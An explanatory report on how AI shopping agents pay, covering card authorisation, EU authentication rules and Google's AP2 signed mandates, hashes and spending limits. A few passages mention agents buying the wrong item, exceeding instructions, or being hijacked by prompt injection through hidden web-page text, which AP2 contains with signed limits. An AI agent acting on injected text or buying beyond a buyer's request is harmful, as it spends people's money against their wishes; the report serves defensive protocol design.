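# Purchase mandates and human confirmation when AI agents buy

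## Background: paying online, and what it is to approve a purchase

A shopping agent is AI software that finds products, fills a cart and can start the payment on behalf of a buyer, the person whose money it spends. Since April 2025, Visa, Mastercard, Google, and OpenAI (with the payments company Stripe) have launched systems that let such an agent complete a purchase. The systems differ in what the buyer has to approve, when, and how anyone can prove the approval later. Some rely on a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy or pay for. Some include a confirmation step, where the buyer must say yes before the agent continues.

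Someone who approves a purchase at a confirmation step may have checked the order line by line, or may just have wanted the pop-up to go away. This difference matters more when an agent does the buying. The easiest way to see why is to look at an ordinary purchase that a person makes unaided.

### One card payment, from click to settlement

Suppose a buyer orders a $90 pair of shoes from an online shop (the merchant). The checkout page shows the total. The buyer types in a card number, an expiry date and the three-digit code from the back of the card, then clicks "buy". The Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work* describes what happens next. The merchant's system sends the amount and the card details to a payment processor, a company that handles card payments for merchants. The processor passes them through the card network (Visa or Mastercard, say) to the issuing bank,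 which gave the buyer the card. The issuing bank approves or declines the payment, and its answer travels back through the network to the merchant's page.

The merchant also has a bank, called the acquiring bank. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) reports how Mastercard executives explained the arrangement to US Federal Reserve analysts. The network carries messages, sets rules and works out what each bank owes. It does not issue cards, extend credit or sign contracts with shops. When the request for $90 arrives, automated checks test whether the card is valid and whether the account is open, in good standing and able to cover the purchase. Mastercard said its network's average response time in 2012 was 130 milliseconds.

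No money has moved when a purchase is approved. The merchant stores the approved transaction with its other sales and sends the batch to its acquiring bank, typically at least once a day. In the next stage, clearing, the network sorts these records and tells each issuing bank what its customers have spent. In the last stage, settlement, the issuing bank pays and the acquiring bank credits the merchant. According to Lloyds Bank's *How online payments work*, approval takes a few seconds and settlement takes up to a few days.

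In the payments industry, "authorisation" means the quick approval that the issuing bank gives a merchant. The term is misleading in discussions of agents, because the bank's approval does not establish whether the buyer gave anyone permission to spend.

### Where the buyer's agreement shows

Verifi's *Chargebacks & Disputes FAQ*, a guide for merchants from a Visa company, describes card authorisation, the first step in a payment, as the only one that directly involves the customer. Any evidence that the buyer agreed to pay therefore has to come from the checkout.

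The click on the merchant's page is one piece of evidence that the buyer approved the purchase. Under European consumer law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the button must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous, and an order placed with a vaguer button does not bind the consumer. The card details are weaker evidence. Herbst-Murphy notes that online merchants often ask for the three-digit code in place of the signature a cardholder would traditionally give in a shop. The code shows that whoever typed it had access to the card's details.

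The issuing bank can ask for more, and in the EU it must unless an exemption applies. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (European Commission, 2018) requires the payer to present at least two of the following: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) and a physical trait (a fingerprint). The check produces a one-time code. Under Article 5, the payer must be told the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and a change to either one invalidates it. This is the closest an ordinary card payment comes to recording what the buyer agreed to, but the code doesn't cover the goods themselves. If the shoes were ordered in the wrong size, the bank's record doesn't show whether the buyer agreed to that size.

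The regulation also lets banks skip the check when the payee is on a list of trusted beneficiaries that the payer drew up earlier, and for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee. It exempts remote payments of up to €30, as long as such payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five, and payments that a real-time analysis rates as low-risk. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, uses the term "frictionless flow" for an online payment that passes in this way. The issuing bank looks at the transaction, the device and the cardholder's history, and accepts the payment without asking the cardholder anything further.

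In a frictionless payment, the click on the merchant's page is almost the only sign that a person wanted to buy. The exemptions for trusted payees and recurring payments let the buyer approve purchases in advance. The payer passes a full check when setting up the list of trusted payees or the series of payments, and later payments can go through without one. Advance permission is therefore older than shopping agents, though under these rules the amount and payee of a recurring payment stay fixed.

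### Signatures, passkeys and payment tokens

The systems for agents are built mostly from existing payment and login technology. A digital signature is a number that software computes from a document and a secret key. The signer keeps the secret ("private") key and gives out a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the number fits the document. If even one digit of the price is changed, the check fails. According to the US *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, by Chen, Moody and colleagues, a signature exposes unauthorised changes, identifies the signer, and gives the recipient evidence to put before a third party. The standard calls this last property non-repudiation, since the signer cannot easily disown the signature later. A signature proves that a particular key signed a particular text, but cryptography cannot show whether the key's owner read it.

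A passkey is a login key that a device holds and its user unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. *How FIDO Works*, from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, explains that when a user registers with a website, the device creates a new pair of keys for that website alone, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. At each login, the site sends a challenge, which is a piece of data for the device to sign. The user unlocks the key, for example with a fingerprint, which never leaves the device. The device then signs the challenge, and the site checks the signature.

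*Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft from the web standards body W3C, adds a price to this kind of login. The browser itself displays the payee and the amount, and code on a malicious page cannot bypass this display. The buyer agrees and unlocks the passkey, the device signs the payment details, and the bank verifies the signature before approving the payment. According to W3C, the bank then knows that the user is valid, what information the browser displayed, and that the user consented. The cryptography supports the first two claims, but consent is inferred from the buyer unlocking the passkey. That inference is reasonable if the buyer chose the item a minute earlier, but weaker if an agent interrupted them while they were doing something else.

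A payment token is a substitute for a card number that works only within set limits of amount, merchant or time. EMVCo's *The What, Why and How of EMV Payment Tokenisation* gives examples of tokens that work only at a single merchant, on a single device or for one type of transaction. A stolen token is much less useful to a thief than a card number, and the issuing bank can often replace it without involving the cardholder. Tokens are useful for purchases by agents because they limit the possible loss. An agent that holds a token for $90 at one shoe shop cannot empty the account, but it can still buy the wrong shoes.

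### When an agent fills the cart

When a shopping agent goes through the same checkout, software reads the total on the merchant's page and presses the carefully worded button, or sends the order over a data connection that has no button. The three-digit code shows only that the agent had the card details, which the buyer may have handed over months ago. If the bank asks for a fingerprint, the buyer's phone shows an amount and the name of a shop. If the bank applies an exemption, the purchase might go from the original request to delivery without anyone looking at it.

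The documentation for AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, starts from the same problem, that current payment systems "assume a human is directly clicking 'buy' on a trusted website". The AP2 specification adds that authentication, authorisation and liability all depend on this direct involvement. Stripe makes a similar point about online shops, where businesses controlled the page while people browsed and clicked. Both companies were promoting a remedy, but the steps of the checkout support their account.

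AP2 breaks the problem into three questions: whether the user gave the agent specific authority for this purchase, whether the request reflects what the user wanted or a mistake by the model, and who is accountable if the transaction turns out to be wrong. Signed records are strong evidence of authority. Establishing what the user wanted is harder, because a model can misread an instruction and the user can then sign the misreading.

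The main launches fell within five months of 2025:

- **29 April:** Mastercard (2025) announced Agent Pay, a programme for payments by registered AI agents.
- **30 April:** Visa announced its equivalent, Visa Intelligent Commerce, in *Find and Buy with AI* (2025).
- **16 September:** Google released AP2 as an open-source protocol. Weiss (2025), in *Google releases AI payments protocol that includes support for stablecoins*, named Coinbase and Salesforce among the partners.
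- **29 September:** OpenAI and Stripe launched Instant Checkout, which lets people in the US buy inside ChatGPT, along with the Agentic Commerce Protocol behind it. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) is the launch statement.

The companies all promise that the buyer stays in control, but they do not all mean the same kind of control, and a buyer could easily have one kind without the other. Visa writes that "Each consumer sets the limits", which describes a decision made in advance. OpenAI writes that users "explicitly confirm each step before any action is taken", which describes a decision made at each step.

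### Four things that a yes can stand for

When a person shops unaided, a single click usually means that they permit the charge, have checked the order, and have chosen the item after some looking around. People also often assume that the click predicts a happy customer. When an agent does the shopping, a person can permit the charge without having checked the order or looked at alternatives, and their approval may not predict whether they will be happy with the purchase.

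*Authorisation* means that the agent had permission to act and that the purchase fell within the permission. Anyone with the records can test this by comparing the two, without knowing what went on in the buyer's head. (Payments law defines the word in its own ways when it decides who bears a loss.)

*Informed approval* is a yes from a buyer who saw the details that mattered, paid attention to them, and would have refused if the request had been wrong. The last condition is the hardest to prove because it concerns a request the buyer never received. The record of a single purchase cannot establish it, so researchers have to show people wrong requests and count the refusals. The opposite of informed approval is rubber-stamping, which means approving a request that one would have approved even if it had been wrong.

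*Choice among options* means that the buyer saw alternatives and picked one. It depends on what happened before the confirmation step. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's product results as unsponsored and ranked by relevance to the user, but the ranking still determines what the user sees. Goldman (2025), in *How OpenAI and Stripe's latest move could blow up online shopping*, expects the assistant to take over more of this selection, and asks whether it will offer several products or only one. If it offers only one, the buyer can still refuse it but has no alternatives to compare it with.

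*Satisfaction with the result* comes afterwards and does not follow from any of the others. A buyer can read every line before approving a purchase and still hate it, or love something an agent bought by exceeding its instructions. Lloyds Bank reminds merchants that distance selling rules give customers 14 days to change their minds.

Three imaginary buyers show the differences. A hurried buyer asks an agent for printer ink, sees a cartridge and a price on a screen, and taps yes without reading. An absent buyer told an agent last week to book a flight if the fare fell below $400, an example from The Shortcut's *Visa is testing AI agents that automatically shop for you*. The agent finds one at $380 and books it overnight. A careful buyer reads the cart, which holds the only pair of shoes the agent showed, and confirms.

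| | Authorisation | Informed approval | Choice among options | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried buyer | Yes | No | No | Depends on whether the cartridge fits |
| Absent buyer | Yes, if the flight meets every stated limit | Perhaps of the limit, not of the flight | Not among flights | Unknown until the buyer sees the booking |
| Careful buyer | Yes | Yes, of this cart | No | Likely |

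A buyer who approves a purchase in a hurry is a problem for anyone who relies on records, because a hurried tap leaves the same record as a careful one, whether or not the cartridge fits. The tap also turns the agent's mistake into the buyer's. If the agent picked the wrong ink, the record now shows a purchase that the buyer authorised, although nobody has done any more checking.

The absent buyer approved a rule, and may have thought hard about it. A $380 flight with two stops and a 5 a.m. departure satisfies the rule, but she never had the chance to refuse that flight, so we don't know whether she would have. Her plans may also have changed during the week. This sort of approval depends on how well the limits capture what she wants, and a price is much easier to write down than a tolerance for layovers.

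The careful buyer would have caught a wrong size, but she could not have known about a better pair at $70, because the screen showed her no alternatives. One could argue that the cheaper pair is part of "what mattered", so her approval was not informed either. The narrower reading seems more useful, because the two failures need different repairs. A clearer screen can help a buyer who overlooks an error in the cart, but if it shows only one finished cart, she still cannot see the options the agent compared. Asking her afterwards would not reveal much either, since she may be pleased with the shoes partly because she does not know about the others.

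## Signed mandates for a purchase the buyer sees

In a direct purchase, the buyer sees and approves the final cart. AP2 calls this "human present". AP2 adds a signature that covers the goods, which the bank's check on an ordinary card payment does not, and ties the payment to that signature. The mandates are much weaker evidence that the buyer wanted those goods than that she approved them.

### The 2025 version and the current one

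Google launched AP2 with more than 60 partners, according to Nicastro's *Google Pushes Standards for Agentic AI Commerce With AP2*. The 2025 version of AP2, v0.1, had three mandates. A Cart Mandate recorded the goods, price, delivery address, payment method and any refund conditions of a finished order. The merchant drew it up and signed it as a promise to fulfil the order, and the buyer then signed it to approve. An Intent Mandate recorded what the buyer wanted before any cart existed, and could include the agent's plain-language restatement of her request. It was mainly for purchases in the buyer's absence, although in the sample flow a buyer who was present also confirmed one. A Payment Mandate went to the card network and the issuing bank, mainly to show them that an AI agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.

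The text of the 2025 documents put the buyer's signature on the Cart Mandate, but the sample cart, for a $120 pair of trainers, had only the merchant's signature. The buyer's authorisation appeared in the accompanying Payment Mandate.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the buyer is buying and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how she pays and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either kind can be closed or open. A closed mandate is for one specific cart and payment, with every item and price fixed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent will complete later, while the buyer is away.

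Research papers written months after the change still describe AP2 by its 2025 names, so a rough translation is useful:

| Name in version 0.1 | Nearest equivalent in version 0.2 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Mandate | Closed Checkout Mandate | The payment method has moved to the Payment Mandate, and the agent now assembles the mandate around a checkout that the merchant has signed |
| Intent Mandate | Open Checkout Mandate plus open Payment Mandate | Limits that software can check have largely taken the place of the plain-language restatement |
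| Payment Mandate | Payment Mandate, open or closed | It now authorises the payment, where the 2025 version mainly signalled that an agent was involved |

Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says mandates start open and close once the checkout is final. That description fits a purchase made while the buyer is absent. In the specification's flow for direct purchases, the buyer signs only closed mandates.

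Google released version 0.2 of AP2 as it handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents this as a transfer of ownership that will keep AP2 independent of any one platform. The FIDO Alliance (2026) was more reserved in its announcement of 28 April, saying that its members will review AP2 and develop it further, together with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a related format for proving what a user authorised. The Alliance's Payments Technical Working Group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa, will do this work. Version 0.2 is the current text, but it is a contribution to a future standard and its details could still change. The latest version remains in a public GitHub repository, according to AP2.

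### Five roles, and a screen without a language model

AP2 divides the work of a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the product, fills the cart and carries documents between the other parties. The merchant supplies the checkout and must confirm that the buyer approved those particular items. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the buyer's payment methods and supplies a payment token. The merchant payment processor handles the merchant's card payments and must check that the token is valid for this checkout. The trusted surface is the screen on which the buyer reads and signs the mandates. The card network and the issuing bank have the same roles as in any card payment.

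A role is a set of duties, and one company can take on several roles or even all five. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a company that makes an agent and also supplies the trusted surface inside its own app. That company could also store the buyer's cards.

The specification calls a role "agentic" if a language model handles its communication with other roles. It expects the shopping agent to be agentic, allows the merchant, the processor and the credential provider to be, and forbids the trusted surface from being so. Every check of a mandate must run in ordinary, predictable code, even at a merchant whose sales assistant is a language model.

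The rule is strict because an agent can be misled before anyone signs anything. AP2 therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker. Even without an attack, a model that composed the confirmation screen could mistakenly describe red shoes while passing along a mandate for blue ones, and the buyer would then sign for a cart she had never seen. Ordinary code can print the mandate's fields exactly as they are.

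In one sample request in the documentation, for a $150 rabbit, the agent supplies the text for the confirmation screen and the contents of the mandates as two separate objects. The trusted surface has to show the buyer the mandates' contents, so a wallet that follows the sample would need to check that the two objects agree.

The rule only makes the screen match the mandate. The shopping agent still writes the mandate's contents after deciding for itself what the buyer wants, and AP2 leaves that decision outside its scope.

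### Buying a $94 pair of shoes

Suppose a buyer asks her agent for red running shoes in size 8, and the agent finds a pair for $94 including delivery. Under version 0.2, the purchase goes as follows.

1. The agent fills a cart at the shop and proceeds to checkout. The merchant returns a signed checkout, a document that lists the shoes, the size, the quantity, the $94 total and the delivery and return terms.
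2. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods the buyer has, and selects a card ending in 4242.
3. The agent assembles the contents of a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate and passes both to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface displays them. The buyer reads (or doesn't), agrees, and proves who she is, perhaps with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates with a key that stands for her.
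5. The agent receives the signed mandates and forwards the Payment Mandate to the credential provider. The provider verifies it, may share it with the card network, and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant checks that the mandate matches the cart as it now stands, and starts the payment.
7. The processor checks the Payment Mandate that came with the token and confirms that it belongs to this checkout.
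8. The merchant and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

The issuing bank still approves or declines the $94 payment, as it would any card payment. A valid mandate gives the bank more information but does not oblige it to pay. Any of the parties can also ask the buyer to complete a further check during the purchase.

Each receipt records the outcome as a status, along with its issuer's name, the time, and a reference to the exact mandate it responds to. If the purchase succeeds, the merchant's receipt adds an order number, and the processor's receipt can add confirmation numbers from the processor and the card network. A refusal also produces a receipt, with an error code. The merchant's receipt goes to the shopping agent, and the processor's goes to the agent, the credential provider and, where relevant, the network. Under AP2, the buyer is expected to hear the result, but neither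 receipt goes directly to her, so she will usually learn it from the agent or her wallet.

A direct purchase doesn't strictly need signed mandates. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often do the job because the buyer approves the final cart, and the merchant and the trusted surface can communicate directly. Google similarly advises merchants who sell through its AI search and assistant that they can add AP2 if they plan to accept purchases in the buyer's absence. The direct flow is still useful to understand because it is the simplest case, and autonomous purchases use the same documents and most of the same checks.

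### How a hash ties the payment to the cart

The merchant sees one mandate and the payment companies see the other, so they need a way to know that both are for the same order. AP2 uses a hash, a short string that software computes from a document of any length. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives an entirely different one. Finding a second document with the same hash is meant to be practically impossible.

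Let *C* be the checkout as the merchant sent it, including the merchant's signature. With AP2's default hash function, SHA-256, the link is:

checkout_hash = SHA-256(*C*) = transaction_id

The Checkout Mandate has a checkout_hash field, and the Payment Mandate has a transaction_id field. In the documentation's sample mandates for a $199 pair of shoes, both fields contain the same 43-character hash. Someone who stole the buyer's approval for a $94 payment could not use it for a different $94 cart, because the hashes would not match.

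AP2's Payment Mandate contains a hash of the cart instead of the whole cart, so the payment companies can check that the payment matches the cart without learning what the buyer bought. Someone who collected the hashes of likely carts could identify the purchase from an ordinary hash by looking for a match, so AP2 requires randomness in the merchant's signature. As a result, two purchases of the same shoes at the same price produce different hashes.

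The shopping agent and the trusted surface handle all of the fields below, although the agent gets only a description of the card and never its full number. The other parties each see a part:

| Field | Value in the example | Who else sees it | Who checks what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | One pair, red, size 8 | Merchant | The merchant compares the approved checkout with its latest one |
| Delivery and returns | Standard delivery, 30-day returns | Merchant | The same comparison covers these terms |
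| Total | $94, or 9400 cents in the Payment Mandate | Merchant, credential provider, network, processor | The merchant checks the total in the cart; the payment companies check that nobody has altered the signed amount |
| Payee | The shoe shop | Merchant, credential provider, network, processor | The payment companies check that nobody has altered it |
| Payment method | Card ending in 4242 | Credential provider, network, processor | The credential provider checks that the agent may use this card |
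| Hash of the checkout | The same 43 characters in both mandates | All of them | The merchant recomputes it; the processor checks that the payment and the checkout share it |

If a dispute arises, someone can bring the two mandates and their receipts together, recompute the hashes and reconstruct the whole order. But during the purchase, nobody on the payment side can tell that the shoes are the wrong colour. The credential provider knows that $94 is going to a shoe shop, which is roughly what a bank knows today.

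AP2's required checks don't include a separate comparison of the cart total with the amount in the Payment Mandate. The buyer can compare the two on the trusted surface. The processor must also make sure that the payment credential is "appropriately scoped" to the checkout, which presumably includes the amount, but AP2 lets the processor decide how.

### When the price changes after signing

Suppose the buyer signs, and a minute later the shop raises the price to $99. Her agent may already have a payment token, because the credential provider issues it before the merchant sees the Checkout Mandate. The agent sends the token and the mandate to the shop.

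AP2 requires the merchant to compare the hash in the mandate with the hash of its latest checkout. The latest checkout lists $99, so the hashes don't match, and the merchant must return a receipt with an error and stop. One of AP2's error codes, "invalid_mandate", is for a mandate that does not approve the requested action. This error is final, so sending the same mandate again won't help. The token is linked to the old checkout, so the processor should refuse it for the new one. To buy the shoes at $99, the agent needs a newly signed checkout and two new mandates, and the buyer has to look at the screen and sign again.

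The old mandate also fails if the new checkout lists a lower price, such as $89, so the buyer gets another prompt for a change she would have welcomed. It fails, too, if the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. Comparing hashes shows whether the checkout changed but not whether the change is serious, so AP2 requires a new prompt after any edit.

A dishonest shop might keep the $94 checkout but try to charge $99. The signed Payment Mandate contains the amount, 9400 cents, so the payment companies have grounds to refuse the charge.

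It is less clear whether the shop may back out of the $94 price. The documentation describes the shop's signature as a signal that the shop will fulfil the cart, and a copy of the signed checkout would show that the shop made the offer. But AP2 leaves updates to a checkout to whatever commerce protocol the shop uses, and an expiry time on a closed mandate is optional. The hash check protects the buyer from paying a price she didn't approve, but it doesn't entitle her to the old price or detect a price that was already too high when she signed.

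### Whose signature it is

The phrase "the buyer signs" covers two arrangements that differ in who holds the key and whom the merchant has to trust.

In AP2's User Credential model, an issuer outside the agent, such as a bank, gives the buyer's wallet a digital credential with a key. The wallet acts as the trusted surface and signs the mandate with that key once the buyer has agreed. A merchant that trusts the issuer can then accept mandates from any agent the buyer uses.

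Under the Trusted Agent Provider model, the company behind the shopping agent keeps the signing key. It shows the buyer the mandates on its own screen, collects her agreement, and can then sign on its server. Merchants and credential providers keep a list of agent companies whose signatures they accept. This model is easier to start with because the buyer needs no credential, but every verifier has to decide whether to trust each agent company. In AP2's description of the direct flow, the trusted surface signs with "user_sk", short for the user's secret key, but a note beneath explains that in this model the key belongs to the agent provider.

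In that arrangement, the buyer does not cryptographically sign anything. The signature proves that a company on the list stated that she approved this cart. The company would find it hard to disown that statement, but if the buyer later denies having approved the shoes, the mandate alone cannot prove that she did, and someone will have to look at the company's records of her login and fingerprint check. The company is also vouching for a purchase that its own agent put together. AP2 requires the company to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach, but a merchant cannot tell from a valid signature whether it has done so.

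The difference is one of degree, because even with an outside credential the merchant trusts the issuer to ensure that the wallet signs only after the buyer consents. An ordinary click is also recorded by an interested company, the shop. A provider's signature improves on the click in one respect, because nobody can quietly edit the exact terms after they are signed. So the agent provider model is a reasonable way to record an order, but "the provider attests that the buyer agreed" describes it better than "the buyer signed". The documentation mentions a directly trusted user key, such as a passkey, as a possible future model. Such a key on the buyer's own device would bring the evidence closer to a signature by the buyer.

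### A valid signature on the wrong shoes

Suppose the agent puts blue shoes in the cart although the buyer asked for red. The merchant signs a checkout for blue shoes, and the trusted surface displays it accurately. The buyer is in a hurry and unlocks her key without reading it. Every hash matches, and every party's checks succeed.

The 2025 version of AP2 includes almost exactly this case in its table of disputes, under the name "Mispick, Approved by User". It lists the signed cart showing the wrong item as the key evidence. The merchant can use that cart to show that the buyer approved the order it shipped, but this doesn't settle who should bear the loss.

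de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, put the limit in general terms: signed mandates are strong evidence for the facts they contain, but do not show that the cart matched the person's request. AP2's documentation is more optimistic. Its answer to the question of what stops a hallucinating agent from making an incorrect purchase is that transactions must rest on signed proof of intent, such as the Checkout Mandate. In a direct purchase, that safeguard works only if the buyer notices the mistake. The notes to the 2025 flow were franker, and called her confirmation "the load bearing step where the user verifies everything".

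A mismatch is also harder to prove afterwards in the current version of AP2. The 2025 flow for direct purchases began with an Intent Mandate, which could contain the agent's restatement of the request. If the restatement specified red running shoes and the order listed blue ones, a reader could see the discrepancy. In version 0.2, a direct purchase produces only closed mandates, which describe the final order and have no field for the buyer's original request. The agent's chat log might show the request, but the log is not part of the signed record. Privacy is one reason to leave it out, since people tell assistants much more than a shop needs to know, and AP2 lists the content of prompts among the things it is meant to protect. The old restatement was limited evidence anyway, because the agent wrote it and could have already misunderstood the request.

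The evidence that the buyer read the cart is weaker still. According to the specification, verified mandates can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". If the trusted surface worked correctly, they are evidence of what it displayed, but like any signature, they cannot show whether the buyer read it.

AP2 defines the trusted surface as an interface that others trust to obtain "informed user consent". Its listed duties are to display the mandates' contents, obtain authorisation and consent, and create the signed mandates. The list doesn't cover how prominently to show the colour or size, or whether to point out that the cart differs from the request. Two companies could both comply with AP2 if one showed a large photograph of the blue shoes and the other showed a line of small print. Khan, Habiba and Khan (2026), in *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce*,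 rightly note that AP2 does not specify what evidence a person needs to approve an agent's action, or whether the product matches its description. Their paper proposes design principles for fashion shopping but has no user experiments yet, so it cannot show which details would help.

Even a buyer who reads everything approves only the cart in front of her. The exact total comes from the checkout the merchant signed, and the agent may reach that stage with only one shop, after comparing offers on less precise information. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues assessed 330 online stores with automated clients that identified themselves openly, and could determine the full price, including all charges, at only 18. That number is low partly because many stores yielded too little evidence to rank, and the researchers describe the work as a pilot. An agent in the same position might reject a shop whose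 real total was $80 because it couldn't work out the delivery charge, and the buyer would see only the signed checkout for $94.

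## Permission given in advance

In a direct purchase, the buyer has to be at the screen when the cart is ready. That doesn't work for someone who wants to buy shoes when the price falls, or tickets that will sell out in minutes. AP2 therefore also covers autonomous purchases, in which the buyer signs limits and leaves, and the agent later buys something within those limits. The buyer approves a rule, which may leave the agent many choices or almost none.

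### From signed limits to an order

Suppose the buyer wants running shoes for less than $120. AP2 requires the agent to restate its interpretation of her request to her. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate, and the trusted surface shows her both. She approves them, proves who she is, and confirms that the agent may buy when she isn't present.

Each open mandate must contain the agent's public key. Only the agent holds the matching private key, so a thief who copied the mandate could not use it. The open Payment Mandate also contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate, which prevents anyone from attaching the buyer's permission to pay to a different shopping list.

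Two days later, the agent finds a pair for $86 and obtains the shop's signed checkout. It fills in a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for that order and signs both with its own key. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates and compares the amount, the payee and the card with her limits before it releases a payment token. The card network may make the same comparison. The shop receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates and compares the cart with her limits before it starts the payment. The processor then checks that all these documents belong together.

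A shop that cannot tell whether a cart meets the limits can return an error called "unresolved_constraint" and bring the buyer back to approve the final cart. AP2 suggests this for requests that don't name a specific product. An autonomous purchase can therefore turn into a direct one, but the shop decides when, and it has an incentive to complete the sale.

If the company behind the agent keeps the signing key, the company signs the limits and its agent signs the purchase, without a signature from the buyer.

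### Ten kinds of limit

AP2 defines two limits for the open Checkout Mandate and eight for the open Payment Mandate:

| Mandate | Limit | What the buyer fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | The shops where the agent may buy |
| Checkout | Line items | The acceptable products for each entry on the shopping list, and the quantity |
| Payment | Amount range | The highest total, the currency and, optionally, the lowest total |
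| Payment | Allowed payees | Who may receive the money |
| Payment | Allowed payment instruments | Which cards or accounts the agent may use |
| Payment | Allowed payment initiation providers | Which companies may start a payment from her account |
| Payment | Execution date | The earliest and latest dates for the payment |
| Payment | Reference | The open Checkout Mandate that the payment belongs to |
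| Payment | Agent recurrence | How often the agent may use the mandate again |
| Payment | Budget | The total for all repeated uses |

A single purchase needs only the first eight.

According to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the line-items limit matches a product only if its code is on the list that the buyer signed. In the paper's example, the list allows one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with the red shoes and the socks passes. A cart with both pairs of shoes fails, so the agent can't add an extra item. A cart without the socks also fails. The limit has no separate field for size or colour. In the sample mandate, "women's 9" is part of the product code. An agent asked for "running shoes, size 42" has to turn the phrase into a list of codes, and the shop checks the list.

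Developers can define new kinds of limit if they specify a name, a format and a method of checking. Any party that doesn't recognise a limit must treat the cart as failing it. This is the safe choice, but it may mean that hardly any shops can sell to a buyer who sets an unusual limit.

The agent must show each party only the parts of the open mandates that the check requires. A shop can learn that it is on the buyer's list without learning which other shops are on it. Her price ceiling is in the Payment Mandate, which AP2 does not send to the merchant. If the shop knew she would pay up to $119, it would have little reason to offer $86. A shop that acts as its own payment processor could presumably still read the ceiling.

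### Short expiry, and no second try without a refusal

AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandates, for a pair of gold trainers costing at most $200, last one hour, and the agent signs the purchase within 20 seconds. Someone waiting for a sale needs a mandate that lasts weeks. The documentation allows for this elsewhere, calling mandates "long-lived" and advising agent developers to notify buyers of purchases and let them manage their active mandates. AP2's list of checks doesn't include whether the buyer has withdrawn her permission. If she changes her mind before the mandate expires, she depends on the agent, or the company that runs it, to stop.

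The agent also must not present an open mandate again until it has received a receipt rejecting the first attempt. Suppose it sends the mandates to one shop and hears nothing for ten minutes. If it then tried another shop, both orders might go through and the buyer would end up with two pairs of shoes. A shop that never answers could therefore hold up the purchase until the mandate expires. Once a single purchase succeeds, the agent should normally retire the mandate.

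This rule is weaker than the price limit because the second shop cannot know about the first. Each shop would check its own cart, find it within the limits and accept it. The credential provider, the network and the processor can more easily notice two payments under one mandate, but AP2 allows rather than requires them to refuse such payments. The main safeguard is inside the agent. One passage assigns it to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", the language model, which AP2 elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. This is probably a mistake, since the implementation notes suggest that ordinary code should guard the agent's key and check each closed mandate before it is signed.

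### Latitude: how much the limits leave open

Call the set of carts that would satisfy the signed limits the mandate's *latitude*. For a mandate *M*:

L(M) = { carts that meet every limit in *M* before *M* expires }

Two simple measures of latitude are the number of listings it contains and the price spread, meaning the dearest price minus the cheapest.

In an invented example where every price includes delivery, a buyer asks for "running shoes, size 42, under $120, within 7 days". Forty listings fit, priced from $78 to $119, a spread of $41. She then specifies a model and a list of approved sellers. Three listings remain, priced from $84 to $89, and the spread falls to $5.

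The spread is the most she could overpay compared with the cheapest listing her limits allow. Under the first mandate, the agent could spend $119 and pass every check, even though a $78 pair also qualified. Under the second, she could overpay by at most $5. But the extra limits that protect her also exclude the $78 pair and leave her with nothing if three listings sell out.

The 40 listings vary in more than price and might include trail shoes, racing shoes and a discontinued model in lime green, whereas the three listings are for the same shoe from different sellers. A buyer can check whether she would mind receiving any of the three, but few people would do that for 40.

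The first request is also awkward to write as an AP2 mandate. The agent would have to list 40 product codes, and the trusted surface would have to display them. Since AP2 makes limits optional, an agent could instead leave the products out, and the mandate would then cover anything under $120 that the permitted shops sell. The buyer might not notice the omission if she had just told the agent that she wanted running shoes.

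Latitude matters most when the agent goes wrong. AP2 assumes that developers cannot prevent prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or message takes control of a language model, so it relies on the mandate's limits to contain the damage. A hijacked agent with the wide mandate could still choose the worst of the 40 pairs, while a good agent would probably choose a decent one. A buyer who signs wide limits therefore relies mostly on the agent's judgement.

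### Wishes that don't fit into a limit

Some wishes are easy to turn into specific instructions. *Agents of Commerce*, an explanation of the 2025 version of AP2, describes a buyer who wants a certain model of running shoe "the moment they go on sale". The agent asks her for a top price, a size and a colour, and she authorises those. The top price replaces "on sale" with little loss of meaning.

"Comfortable" is harder to check. The agent can read reviews and list shoes that other runners found comfortable, but the shop will check only whether the product code is on that list. The buyer has to wear the shoes to find out whether they suit her feet, so a sensible limit would name a model she has worn before or a shop with free returns.

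Whether a purchase satisfies a request for "a gift she will like" depends on the tastes of a third person, and the agent and the shop may know nothing about her. The buyer could give the agent a wish list, which turns the request into product codes. Without one, the only part of the request anyone can check is the price.

The condition "only if the reviews look real" depends on the evidence at the time of purchase. An agent could reasonably try to judge whether that condition is met, and a developer could define a new limit for it. But under AP2 the merchant checks the limits on the cart, so a shop with fake reviews would be certifying that its own reviews looked genuine. An independent review-checking service could judge the reviews instead, if the shop supported the new limit.

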